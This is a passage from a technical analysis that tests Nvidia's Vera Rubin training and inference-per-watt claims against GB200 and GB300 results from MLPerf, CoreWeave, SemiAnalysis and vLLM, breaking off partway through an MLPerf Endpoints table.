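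For example, suppose a step on a GB200 system takes 10 seconds of calculation and 6 seconds of communication, and the two overlap completely, so the step lasts 10 seconds. On Rubin the calculation takes 2.9 seconds and the communication 3.6, so the step lasts 3.6 seconds and the gain is 2.8x. With 8 seconds of communication on the GB200, the gain would be only 2.1x. Nvidia has cut the NVLink bandwidth since the launch. With the 3.6 TB/s it originally announced, the gain in the first example would have been 3.3x.

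Finally, the GB200 cluster in the projection is four times as large, so it spends more time exchanging results and also fails more often. If the two kinds of GPU are equally reliable, a job on 44,000 GPUs has four times as many failures as a job on 11,000, and after many of those failures the job has to restart from its last checkpoint.

### The MLPerf results of November 2026

The best public evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry body MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. Companies run the tests on their own equipment and submit the results for peer review. Because timing ends only when the model reaches the target accuracy, a company can't get a better result by using number formats so coarse that the model learns badly.

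Vera Rubin made its first appearance in version 6.1, which MLCommons published on 16 November 2026. In a technical article of the same day, Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300 on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of training | GPUs | Gain per GPU over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining, MoE language model | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining, MoE language model | 64 | 1.6x |
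| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining, dense language model | 72 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning, dense language model | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5x |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning, MoE language model | 64 | 1.4x |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4x |

"Dense" in this table describes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average.

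DeepSeek-V3 is the benchmark closest to Nvidia's scenario, since it is the largest MoE model in the set and the test covers pretraining. With 1,024 GPUs each, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the GB300 took 8.03, so Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. The other six benchmarks show gains of 1.4x to 1.6x, well below the increase in 4-bit or 8-bit peak speed. Small models probably don't require enough arithmetic to keep the new GPUs busy, and some parts of training still use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, for which Rubin's speed has improved much less. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model is the second largest in the table and is tied for the lowest ratio. If size does matter, though, a model with 10 trillion parameters might gain more than DeepSeek-V3 does.

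Vera Rubin's training speed also grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a time of 16 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. With perfect scaling, 1,024 GPUs would take four minutes. They took 4.14, an efficiency of about 97%. This is encouraging for Nvidia's scenario, but 1,024 GPUs fill only about 14 racks, and the projected run needs at least ten times as many GPUs.

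The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result of the round came from the older GB300. Nvidia ran it on 10,240 GPUs, ten times as many as in its largest Vera Rubin run, so the result doesn't show which chip is faster. It does show that in November Nvidia could assemble a much larger test cluster from GB300s than the one it entered with Rubin GPUs. Microsoft Azure also submitted a run with 10,240 GPUs, using GB200s.

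These tests are far smaller than the run behind the fourfold claim. At Nvidia's record speed, 1,024 GB300 GPUs process about three billion tokens in 8.03 minutes. The projected run uses 100 trillion tokens and a model with more than 13 times as many active parameters, so it requires over 400,000 times as much arithmetic. A test lasting a few minutes also misses most of the breakdowns, slow GPUs and restarts that delay a month-long run.

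### From the GB300 to the GB200

Nvidia's claim compares Vera Rubin with the GB200, so a result of twice the GB300's performance doesn't refute it. The previous round of MLPerf Training, version 6.0, came out in June 2026 and included both Blackwell racks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark* lists the DeepSeek-V3 training times by number of GPUs. The table combines them with the November results.

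| GPUs | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes | Vera Rubin, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.4 (June) | 27.6 (June) | 16 (November) |
| 1,024 | – | 8.03 (November) | 4.14 (November) |
| 2,048 | 7.8 (June) | 5.5 (June) | – |
| 4,096 | 4.4 (June) | 3.1 (June) | – |
| 8,192 | 3.3 (June) | 2.0 (June) | – |

With 256 GPUs, Vera Rubin was 2.1 times as fast as the GB200. The table has no GB200 time for 1,024 GPUs, but the GB300 was 1.2 times as fast as the GB200 with 256 GPUs and 1.4 times as fast with 2,048. If the GB300's advantage with 1,024 GPUs is between those two figures, Vera Rubin is 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the GB200 at that size, which is a clear improvement but well below the claimed four times.

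The results in the table can also be compared the way Nvidia chose, with the time fixed and the number of GPUs varying. In November, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished in 4.14 minutes, and in June, 4,096 GB200 GPUs took 4.4 minutes. By this comparison, Vera Rubin was slightly faster with a quarter of the GPUs.

This does not confirm the claim. In June, 4,096 GB200 GPUs finished only 7.6 times as fast as 256, although there were 16 times as many, so more than half of the added capacity was wasted. This is probably partly because the benchmark is short. A larger cluster usually processes more tokens between weight updates, and past a certain point the model then needs more tokens in total to reach the same accuracy. A run with 100 trillion tokens can use a large cluster far more efficiently. A month-long run should therefore waste less capacity, and the ratio should be closer to the one for equal numbers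 of GPUs.

The different dates are a problem for both comparisons, because Nvidia's software improves quickly. According to Nvidia, the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1.30 to 1.65 petaflops per GPU in three months on unchanged hardware. Its engineers combined many small improvements. For instance, they kept the GPUs from waiting for instructions from the CPU, which matters more as clusters grow, and divided the model's layers more evenly among the GPUs. If the GB200 gained from similar work between June and November, Vera Rubin's true lead over it is smaller than the table suggests.

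Nvidia's comparison of its two Blackwell systems shows how much the age of the software can matter. Its article on the DeepSeek-V3 record compares 1.65 petaflops on the GB300 with 0.61 in "earlier GB200 NVL72 results" and calls this a gain of about three times "in a single generation". But in the June benchmark, the GB300 was only 1.2 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of GPUs, so most of the apparent hardware gain must have come from newer software.

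The same problem may affect the fourfold claim. Nvidia first published it in January 2026 and didn't specify in the footnote which GB200 software it used for the projection. A Rubin GPU running at 3.3 petaflops would be more than five times as fast when measured against the old figure of 0.61 petaflops, and two to three times as fast when measured against the GB200's June results. A buyer who owns GB200 racks and keeps the software up to date should expect the smaller gain.

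### How much better software could help

Vera Rubin's software was new in November, so its results are likely to improve. Nvidia reports that reruns with a later version, outside the official round, have already shortened its times on Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and DLRMv4. Utilization also appears to have room to improve, since a Rubin GPU at 3.3 petaflops runs at 19% of its 8-bit peak, compared with 33% for the GB300 in the record run. If Rubin reached 33%, it would train 3.5 times as fast as the GB300.

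Rubin may never reach the claimed fourfold gain. Its arithmetic speed has improved more than its memory bandwidth and NVLink have, so the GPUs may spend a larger share of their time waiting for data however well engineers write the software. The GB300 became 1.5 times as fast in six months. If Rubin does the same while Blackwell does not improve, its estimated lead over the GB200 at 1,024 GPUs will rise from 2.3x–2.8x to 3.5x–4.1x. A fourfold gain over June's GB200 results is therefore quite possible within a year or so. But some future software gains will also reach the older racks, so a fourfold lead over a GB200 with equally recent software seems much less likely, at least for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

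### Reinforcement learning at Cognition

One published result does come close to the claimed four times. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was the first customer to run production work on CoreWeave's Vera Rubin racks. Jin (2026), in *Покупать физический сервер необязательно*, reports that Cognition's reinforcement learning got 3.8 times as much throughput per GPU as on the GB200.

This is real work by a paying customer, and it uses the same baseline as Nvidia's claim. But reinforcement learning is partly inference, because the model must generate whole attempts at a task before it can learn from them. For a coding agent, these attempts can be very long. A rack that is much faster at inference will therefore speed up this kind of training even if it speeds up pretraining less, and Nvidia's projection is for pretraining. Jin's article doesn't give the number of GPUs or the software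 versions either.

MLPerf's reinforcement learning benchmark showed a much smaller gain of 1.4x over the GB300. The choice of baseline explains only part of the gap. The GB300's largest lead over the GB200 in the June round was about 1.6x, and even if that applied here, the gain over the GB200 would be about 2.2x. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, tasks or software. Developers who spend much of their budget on reinforcement learning may therefore see anything from a modest gain to a nearly fourfold one, depending on how much text their models generate in training.

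### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would be a shorter version of Nvidia's scenario. An independent group would train the same MoE model, with at least a trillion parameters, on GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin clusters. Each cluster would run current software and the number format that works best on it, which the group would publish. Because the claim is about how many GPUs a job needs to meet a deadline, the group would adjust the size of each cluster until all three processed the same number of tokens per day.

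The Vera Rubin cluster should have several thousand GPUs, because the November results stop at 1,024 and the projected run uses far more. A week would be long enough for broken links and restarts to affect the result. It would also let the testers check whether the model learns equally well on all three systems, which matters most if one trains in 4-bit numbers and another doesn't.

Tests of the claim should also measure electricity use. Nvidia attributes part of the GB300's lead over the GB200 to a larger power budget. If each GPU draws more power, a cluster with a quarter of the GPUs would use more than a quarter of the electricity.

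## The claim of ten times the inference per watt, tested on single requests

Nvidia bases its tenfold inference claim on one model and one kind of request. A footnote on its product page lists the model as Kimi-K2-Thinking, a trillion-parameter MoE model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each request has 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Nvidia compares tokens per second per megawatt for Vera Rubin and GB200 racks, and claims the newer racks produce "up to 10x" more.

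In each independent request, the model reads one input and writes one answer. Agents that work for hours and reread a growing history load the hardware differently.

The footnote doesn't give the speed at which each user receives the answer, although the ratio depends heavily on it, as the example of the imaginary racks A and B showed. Nvidia evidently means fast answers, because Huang placed the tenfold gain in the most valuable price tier in his keynote, and the product page describes the matching cost claim as one for "highly interactive" AI. The footnote also omits the age of the GB200's software, which turned out to matter a great deal.

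### Why the gain can exceed the peak speeds

A tenfold gain per watt is harder to reach than a tenfold gain per GPU, because a Rubin GPU uses more power. The costs per token and tokens per megawatt that Ibarra and colleagues published in July 2026 together imply about 3.4 kW for each Rubin GPU, including its share of cooling and other overheads, and about 2.1 kW for each GB200 GPU. That is a ratio of 1.6, which shrinks every hardware gain:

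| | Gain per GPU over GB200 | Gain per watt over GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 3.5x | 2.2x |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4x | 1.5x |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.7x | 1.0x |
| Memory capacity | 1.5x | 1.0x |

To produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt, each Rubin GPU has to produce about 16 times as many as a GB200 GPU.

Inference performance has risen faster than peak speed before. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index by the research institute Epoch AI that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives the GB300 about 25 times the inference capacity of Nvidia's older H100 on modelled agent workloads, but the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. However, the H100 had no 4-bit arithmetic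 and usually came in servers of eight GPUs. Blackwell introduced the 4-bit circuits and the 72-GPU rack, so Rubin can't improve on Blackwell by adding them.

The same goes for most of the software techniques behind fast inference. Storing weights in four bits instead of eight halves the memory traffic, but it does so on both racks. Rubin does add a 3-bit mode, in which each weight is an index into a table of eight values shared by a block of 512 weights. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,094 GB in this mode and about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format, so four Rubin GPUs could hold them instead of six. One table for every 512 weights is coarse compared with NVFP4, which has a separate scale factor for every 16. The loss of accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the eight values.

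Spreading the experts over many GPUs has a bigger effect. DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them. If eight GPUs share the model, each holds 32 experts per layer and has to read nearly all of them at every decode step. If 64 GPUs share it, each holds four. The whole model is about 336 GB in 4-bit form. With eight GPUs, a GB200 GPU takes 5.2 milliseconds to read its share and a Rubin GPU takes 2.2 milliseconds. With 64, those times fall to 0.7 and 0.3 milliseconds. Each expert also receives tokens from the users of all 64 GPUs, so the GPU does more work with every weight it reads.

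SemiAnalysis measured the benefit on Blackwell. At 125 tokens a second per user, a GB200 rack running R1 had up to 4.4 times the throughput per GPU of eight-GPU servers with the closely related B200 chip. SemiAnalysis also reports that a similar layout raised peak throughput on Kimi K2.5 from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens a second per GPU.

Operators can also assign prefill and decode to separate groups of GPUs. On a shared GPU, each long new input delays the next token for every waiting user. Separate groups avoid this delay, and each can use the batch size that suits it. In principle this helps Rubin more, since prefill depends on arithmetic, which has improved most. But when answers are fast, prefill uses little of the hardware's time. Reading 8,000 tokens with R1 takes about 0.2 seconds on a GB200 GPU running at 30% of its peak. In the test described below, a GB200 GPU finished a 1,000-token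 answer only once every six seconds, so prefill would have occupied it for about 3% of the time. Nearly all of Rubin's gain must therefore have come from decode.

Speculative decoding lets a model generate several tokens in one pass. A small extra module predicts the next token or two, and the main model checks these predictions while it computes its own next token, keeping those that match. If a single prediction is right 80% of the time, each pass yields 1.8 tokens on average. A provider that promises 150 tokens a second then has 12 milliseconds for each pass instead of 6.7. Checking predictions takes extra arithmetic, and Rubin has more spare capacity for it when batches are large.

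If 64 GPUs share the experts, reading the weights takes only a small part of those 12 milliseconds, and much of the rest is waiting. R1 has 58 MoE layers, and the GPUs exchange tokens twice in each, so a delay of 20 microseconds per exchange adds 2.3 milliseconds to every pass. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* show how far such delays keep real systems from the memory limit. Eight B200 GPUs have enough bandwidth to give one user of the GLM-5 model about 3,000 tokens a second. By August 2026, the fastest that any conventional software had run the model with 8,000-token inputs was 181 tokens a second, on a GB300 rack.

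Several of Rubin's improvements shorten these waits but don't appear in any table of peak speeds. Ibarra and colleagues report that its GPUs exchange fewer messages when they send data over NVLink, and that one small program can start on part of the chip before the previous one has finished everywhere. The developers of the open-source inference software vLLM say that Rubin computes exponentials, which attention needs in large numbers, two to four times as fast as the GB200. vLLM (2026) also reports a fivefold gain in 4-bit speed, but that figure again divides Rubin's sparse peak by Blackwell's dense one. Memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has probably not improved.

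Larger models also gain from larger memory. SemiAnalysis found that on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300's 50% larger memory allowed a layout that didn't fit on the GB200. In the middle of the curve, this gave the GB300 2.3 times the GB200's performance per dollar, although each GPU cost 20% more. Rubin has as much memory as the GB300. Nvidia compared Rubin with the GB200 on a trillion-parameter model, so the improvement it reports may include a gain that the GB300 had already made.

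### CoreWeave's test of July 2026

CoreWeave published the first measurements of a working Vera Rubin rack on 21 July 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 on Vera Rubin and on the GB200, and the Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt at the same speed per user. CoreWeave says it enabled all the major inference techniques on both: 4-bit weights, experts spread over many GPUs, multi-token prediction (a form of speculative decoding), and separate prefill and decode.

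Ibarra and colleagues report that each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that the tenfold gap was at about 150 tokens a second per user. CoreWeave counted only output tokens but divided them by the power of all the GPUs, including those doing prefill. The power figure also covers cooling and other overheads.

*NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the chart shows 800,000 tokens a second per megawatt for Vera Rubin and 80,000 for the GB200. The headline says that both racks ran "at the same 150MW", which looks like a misreading of the 150 tokens a second. A 150 MW supply would run about 70,000 GB200 GPUs, so a total of 80,000 tokens a second would be only about one token a second per GPU.

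At 150 tokens a second per user, a megawatt of Vera Rubin could serve about 5,300 users at once, and a megawatt of GB200 about 530. That is 18 users per GPU on Rubin and roughly one on GB200, so the older rack was getting almost no benefit from batching.

The rack was an engineering sample from Dell, built before regular production, and it had no network connecting it to other racks. The test did exercise the NVLink wiring, since the experts were on many GPUs and intermediate results had to pass between prefill and decode. Ibarra and colleagues count this in its favor, because the wiring of the first GB200 racks was unreliable. But large services spread their work over many racks, and a test of one rack can't measure how well that works. CoreWeave gives the NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s, a figure Nvidia later cut to 216, so production racks may have less NVLink bandwidth than the sample.

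The test only approximates Nvidia's scenario. It used R1, which has two-thirds as many parameters as Kimi-K2-Thinking, and much shorter requests. Both differences probably worked against Rubin, whose larger and faster memory should help most with big models and long texts. Ibarra and colleagues make this point about model size, and also complain that few people still used R1.

They had not independently verified the numbers. CoreWeave works closely with Nvidia and rents out its hardware, so it has an interest in a good result. It also describes three unnamed customers who expect similar gains, but these expectations are not measurements.

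### The same results against newer Blackwell software

Both racks used the same techniques, but their software differed in age. Ibarra and colleagues noticed that CoreWeave's GB200 results dated from 2025, so they also compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with July 2026 measurements from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark. InferenceX normally divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone, so they first recalculated its figures to include the power of the prefill GPUs. The table gives Vera Rubin's lead in output tokens per megawatt.

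| Tokens per second for each user | Lead over GB200, 2025 software | Lead over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | under 3x | about 2x (up to 100) |
| 150 | about 10x | between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | about 6x | about 4x |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4x |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

The tenfold gain holds at one speed, against one baseline. Ibarra and colleagues say 150 tokens a second is about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that developers of frontier models were selling in July, which puts fast mode at about 100 tokens a second. Up to that speed, which most chatbots don't reach, Vera Rubin produced only about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300.

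The tenfold lead at 150 tokens a second also looks odd next to the other figures. If the new rack is 2.4 times as fast and uses 1.6 times the power, and the old rack's limit is 250 tokens a second, the simple model of racks A and B predicts leads per megawatt of 2.1x at 100 tokens a second, 2.8x at 150 and 5x at 200. The predictions for 100 and 200 are close to CoreWeave's and SemiAnalysis's data, but the one for 150 is far below tenfold. The fit may be partly luck, because real curves combine many different layouts of the AI model. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 2025 software performed badly at middle speeds and that later versions fixed this.

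Nvidia's claim compares Vera Rubin with the GB200, so the GB200's performance with July 2026 software matters too. Ibarra and colleagues found that Vera Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much at 200 to 250. In their figures for the 2025 software, Rubin's lead per megawatt was about 1.2 times its lead in cost. Applying that ratio to the newer results gives Rubin a lead per megawatt of roughly 1.8x at the lower speeds and 3.6x at the higher ones. Its lead over the GB300 is similar. On R1, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 produced 9% more tokens per GPU than the GB200 at 93 tokens a second and 29% more at 162, but the GB300's higher power use cancels part of that gain.

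One sentence in the opening of the July analysis contradicts these figures, evidently because it names the wrong rack. It says that Vera Rubin delivers "5.4x performance per MW" over the GB200 "today". The body gives 5.4x as the lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens a second, and says that the GB200 can't run that fast. The cost section also gives a fivefold advantage over the GB300 at that speed.

Even for the GB300, 5.4x is a poor summary, because it comes from the last point on that rack's curve, where the hardware serves very few users. Vera Rubin produced 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt there, enough for about 320 users, compared with about 60 for the GB300. Vera Rubin's own throughput at that point is an eighth of what it was at 150 tokens a second per user.

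At 350 tokens a second, Vera Rubin still served about 200 users per megawatt, while neither Blackwell rack could serve any. This is a new ability, so the gain can't be expressed as a ratio, though Blackwell's limit may be partly due to software. In SemiAnalysis tests with the same input and output lengths, TileRT, a program that runs the whole decode stage as one continuous job instead of thousands of short ones, reached 340 tokens a second with GLM-5 on eight B200 GPUs. TileRT could serve only one user at a time, so it would not have closed the gap in throughput.

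### Early software or current software

Nvidia has a reasonable argument for the older baseline. Software for a new chip improves quickly, and in July Vera Rubin's was a few weeks old, so comparing the new rack with one that engineers had been tuning for more than a year makes the new hardware look worse than it is. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that software raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone made the GB300 up to 2.7 times as fast in the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference as in the previous round. CoreWeave calls its result a starting point. The 2025 software was also only months old when Nvidia first advertised the tenfold gain.

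The weakness in this argument is that Vera Rubin started with software developed for Blackwell. GPU software consists largely of kernels, small programs that each perform one step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Blackwell couldn't run the kernels written for Hopper, so engineers had to rewrite them, which made the GB200's first results worse. Rubin runs Blackwell's kernels unchanged, as both Ibarra and colleagues and vLLM confirm, so its first results already benefit from much of the work done on Blackwell's software since 2025. Comparing them with the GB200's first results therefore attributes part of the programmers' progress to the hardware.

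Ibarra and colleagues prefer to compare results from the same date, and for most purposes they are right, because an operator deciding in late 2026 whether to buy Vera Rubin or keep running GB200s can install the current software on either. The comparison of early results is more useful as a hint about future performance, because kernels written specially for Rubin should widen its lead.

If Blackwell improves no further, Vera Rubin would still need to improve about 2.8-fold at 200 tokens a second to produce ten times as much inference per megawatt as the GB200 did in July. That is conceivable, given how Blackwell has improved. At 100 tokens a second and below, Vera Rubin would need to improve more than fivefold. That seems out of reach, because large batches already keep the hardware busy at those speeds and Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth per watt is only 1.5 times the GB200's.

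### The MLPerf Inference results of September 2026

Vera Rubin entered MLPerf Inference, the counterpart of the training benchmark, in version 6.1, which MLCommons published in mid-September 2026. These results are peer-reviewed, which makes them stronger evidence than CoreWeave's. They also used the GB300 as the baseline, with software of the same date.

Nvidia announced "up to 3.7x higher throughput" than the GB300. vLLM's account of the same result shows that the maximum comes from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. MLPerf's model of this type, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, processes product pictures and descriptions from the shopping platform Shopify. The model probably reads a lot and writes little in this task, so arithmetic should limit its speed more than memory does. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300's, close to the measured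 gain.

The gain was much smaller on DeepSeek R1. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300. This must be a comparison between equal numbers of GPUs. The article also mentions a 288-GPU GB300 system, but if the 95% were relative to that system, each Rubin GPU would have been almost eight times as fast, more than double Nvidia's own maximum. R1 is a reasoning model that writes long answers, so memory bandwidth should matter more. A speedup of 1.95 times is plausible for a GPU with 2.4 times the bandwidth.

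Neither figure accounts for power. By Ibarra and colleagues' figures, a Rubin GPU needs about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300 GPU, which would reduce the gains per watt to about 2.6x on the vision-language model and 1.4x on R1. The R1 result is lower than the twofold lead that SemiAnalysis found at low speeds. The two tests use different inputs and time limits, and MLPerf scores systems on total throughput, which favors large batches and slow answers, the conditions in which the old rack comes closest to the new one.

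Software updates also raise the baseline quickly. Between MLPerf versions 6.0 and 6.1, about five months apart, Nvidia's software became up to 1.6 times as fast on the same hardware. Two consecutive 1.6x gains would compound to almost 2.6x, more than Vera Rubin's 1.95x lead on R1.

### The missing independent curve

InferenceX would be the natural benchmark for checking the claim on single requests. It publishes its code, repeats its measurements as software changes, and shows throughput across a range of speeds instead of at one chosen speed. On one of its curves for GLM-5, throughput per GPU falls from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second as the speed for each user rises from 25 to 260 tokens a second.

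Nvidia promised in July to submit verifiable Vera Rubin results to InferenceX by the end of September. On 10 August, SemiAnalysis still described this as a commitment, and no single-request curve for the rack seems to have followed by early December. Nvidia did run its own measurements in August using AgentX, SemiAnalysis's collection of recorded coding sessions. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain over the GB300 that is three times the gain Nvidia had claimed over the GB200.

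## Tests on long agent sessions

Nvidia's largest measured gains for Vera Rubin are on AI agent workloads, which load a rack very differently from the single requests in CoreWeave's test. Nvidia reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt in August 2026, and more than ten times in November on a different benchmark. Both figures exceed the original tenfold claim, which was relative to the weaker GB200.

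### How agents load the hardware

A coding agent works in many short turns. It reads a file, writes a few lines, runs a program and checks the result, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Each turn sends the model a new request containing everything that has happened so far. Nvidia puts typical chat and summarization requests at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, while an agent's input can reach hundreds of thousands. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median input of 88,000 tokens for recorded coding sessions. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens, and one in a hundred more than 675,000.

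The model has already processed almost all of this text in earlier turns. If the KV cache from those turns still exists, the GPUs only have to process the new text. In an earlier description of the same benchmark, SemiAnalysis gave a median input of 140,000 tokens and calculated that a perfect cache would typically cover 99.2% of a request's input.

The table shows estimates of how long one GPU would spend on prefill for a 140,000-token request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. The estimates assume two operations per active parameter for each token and a GPU running at 30% of its peak dense 4-bit throughput. They exclude attention, which would add to every time.

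| Share of input in the cache | Tokens to process | GB300 GPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 1,120 | 0.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 95% | 7,000 | 0.15 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 80% | 28,000 | 0.61 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| None | 140,000 | 3.0 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

A fall in the cache hit rate from 99.2% to 95% multiplies the prefill work by six. A GB300 GPU at 99.2% would finish sooner than a Rubin GPU at 95%.

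Memory capacity therefore matters as well as speed, because the caches of paused agents take up space that active agents could use. The software can move caches to the CPUs' memory before using solid-state drives like those in the STX racks. The CPUs' memory is smaller than the drives but faster. A rack with more memory can keep more sessions ready to continue.

Ibarra and colleagues predicted in July that agentic coding would suit Rubin better than CoreWeave's short requests did. Rubin's extra GPU memory is an advantage only over the GB200, but Rubin also has more CPU memory and more bandwidth.

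A model's design also affects how much memory a session needs. In Kimi K3, three of every four attention layers compress the whole conversation into a record of fixed size, so in principle their cache doesn't grow. But an agent's next request may continue from an earlier point in the text, and the software can't recover an earlier record from the latest one. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM therefore saves a copy of the record every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. The cache still grows, though more slowly than in an ordinary model.

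Agents also send requests in bursts, because one agent may start several sub-agents at once. SemiAnalysis found that a rack tuned for higher throughput has to handle larger bursts of prefill, and that users then wait longer for the first token. In short turns, this wait makes up much of the total time. A 300-token reply at 200 tokens a second takes 1.5 seconds to generate, but if the first token takes two seconds to arrive, the whole reply takes 3.5 seconds, or 86 tokens a second. The term for this lower rate in agent benchmarks is end-to-end interactivity.

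### AgentX and the 30x figure

SemiAnalysis released its agent benchmark, AgentX, on 24 August 2026, the day Nvidia announced the 30x figure. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that the recorded sessions cost more than $3 million to produce. The longest contexts exceed a million tokens, and systems read over 95% of the input from their caches.

According to a technical article by Nvidia, the sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays each one turn by turn, with the original input and output lengths and the original pauses for tools. Every system therefore receives the same traffic, and waiting sessions take up memory as they would in a real service. But because the pauses are fixed, the results leave out any benefit from the Vera CPUs running the agent's programs faster.

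The 30x figure applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 160 tokens a second per user. Nvidia says Vera Rubin outperforms the GB300 at every speed, but 30x is the maximum gain. Nvidia published the figure alongside a claimed 35-fold reduction in cost per token.

Such a large ratio almost certainly means that the GB300 was close to the fastest speed it could offer. A Rubin GPU uses about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300 GPU, so 30x per megawatt is about 42x per GPU. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the GB300's. The simple model of racks A and B shows how the gain depends on how near the old rack is to its limit:

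| Speed per user, as a share of the old rack's maximum | Gain per GPU | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8x | 2.7x |
| 80% | 8x | 5.7x |
| 90% | 15x | 11x |
| 97% | 48x | 34x |

In this model, the gain triples between 90% and 97%, so a small change in the chosen speed would have produced a very different headline figure. The model leaves out cache recomputation. If the GB300 had to do more of it than Vera Rubin, the gain could have reached 30-fold at a somewhat lower speed.

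A later AgentX result, reported by vLLM in October, shows a much smaller gain of 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU at the same interactivity. A Rubin GPU uses about 1.6 times as much power as a GB200 GPU, so throughput per watt is about 4.9 times as high. The GB200 rack is also a weaker baseline than the rack in Nvidia's comparison. Nvidia's engineers contributed to the vLLM work too. The two results may have been measured at different speeds, so they don't necessarily conflict, but an operator planning an ordinary agent service has more reason to expect a gain close to the smaller one.

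vLLM expects its figure to rise. Some of its programs for attention and for the experts are already tuned for Rubin, and it now also stores each expert's weights in the memory nearest to the part of the chip that uses them. This shortens the path for the data that decode reads most.

### The review by SemiAnalysis

Nvidia said its August measurements were awaiting review by SemiAnalysis. Quilici and colleagues expected Rubin results by the end of that month and promised an update within three to four weeks. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), a 5 November article about Google's competing chips, lists the Vera Rubin rack among the systems now covered by InferenceX, the suite that includes AgentX.

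Inclusion in the benchmark does not confirm a particular ratio, and SemiAnalysis had apparently not published a verdict on the 30x figure by early December. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia in mid-November, says Vera Rubin leads on AgentX but doesn't repeat the figure. It is best treated as Nvidia's own measurement at a favorable speed.

It may also be out of date, because software for this workload was changing within days. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, by one measure of performance per dollar, until new vLLM code changed the ranking around 21 August. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to public inference software that developers made using AgentX as a guide. The GB300 has kept improving too. Shan and colleagues report that after Google's chip beat it on a Qwen model, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents work on its software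 at night and on weekends.

### MLPerf Endpoints v1.0

The November result comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark from MLCommons, which also runs MLPerf Training. It opened to rolling submissions in the second quarter of the year, so companies can enter results without waiting for a fixed round (MLCommons, 2026). The benchmark sends requests to a model through an API, as paying customers' software would. The *MLPerf Endpoints* site plots each system's throughput against its speed per user and against concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once.

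Version 1.0 of the benchmark uses recorded coding sessions and business workflows. Nvidia (2026) reports that the median context in the longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference values. A separate evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tests whether the model can still complete whole tasks. These checks could reveal that a company had sped up its system by degrading the model, which a test of speed alone would not show.

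Nvidia's headline is about Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The upper part of the table gives the figures from Nvidia's footnote, and the last four rows are derived from them.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Concurrent queries | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
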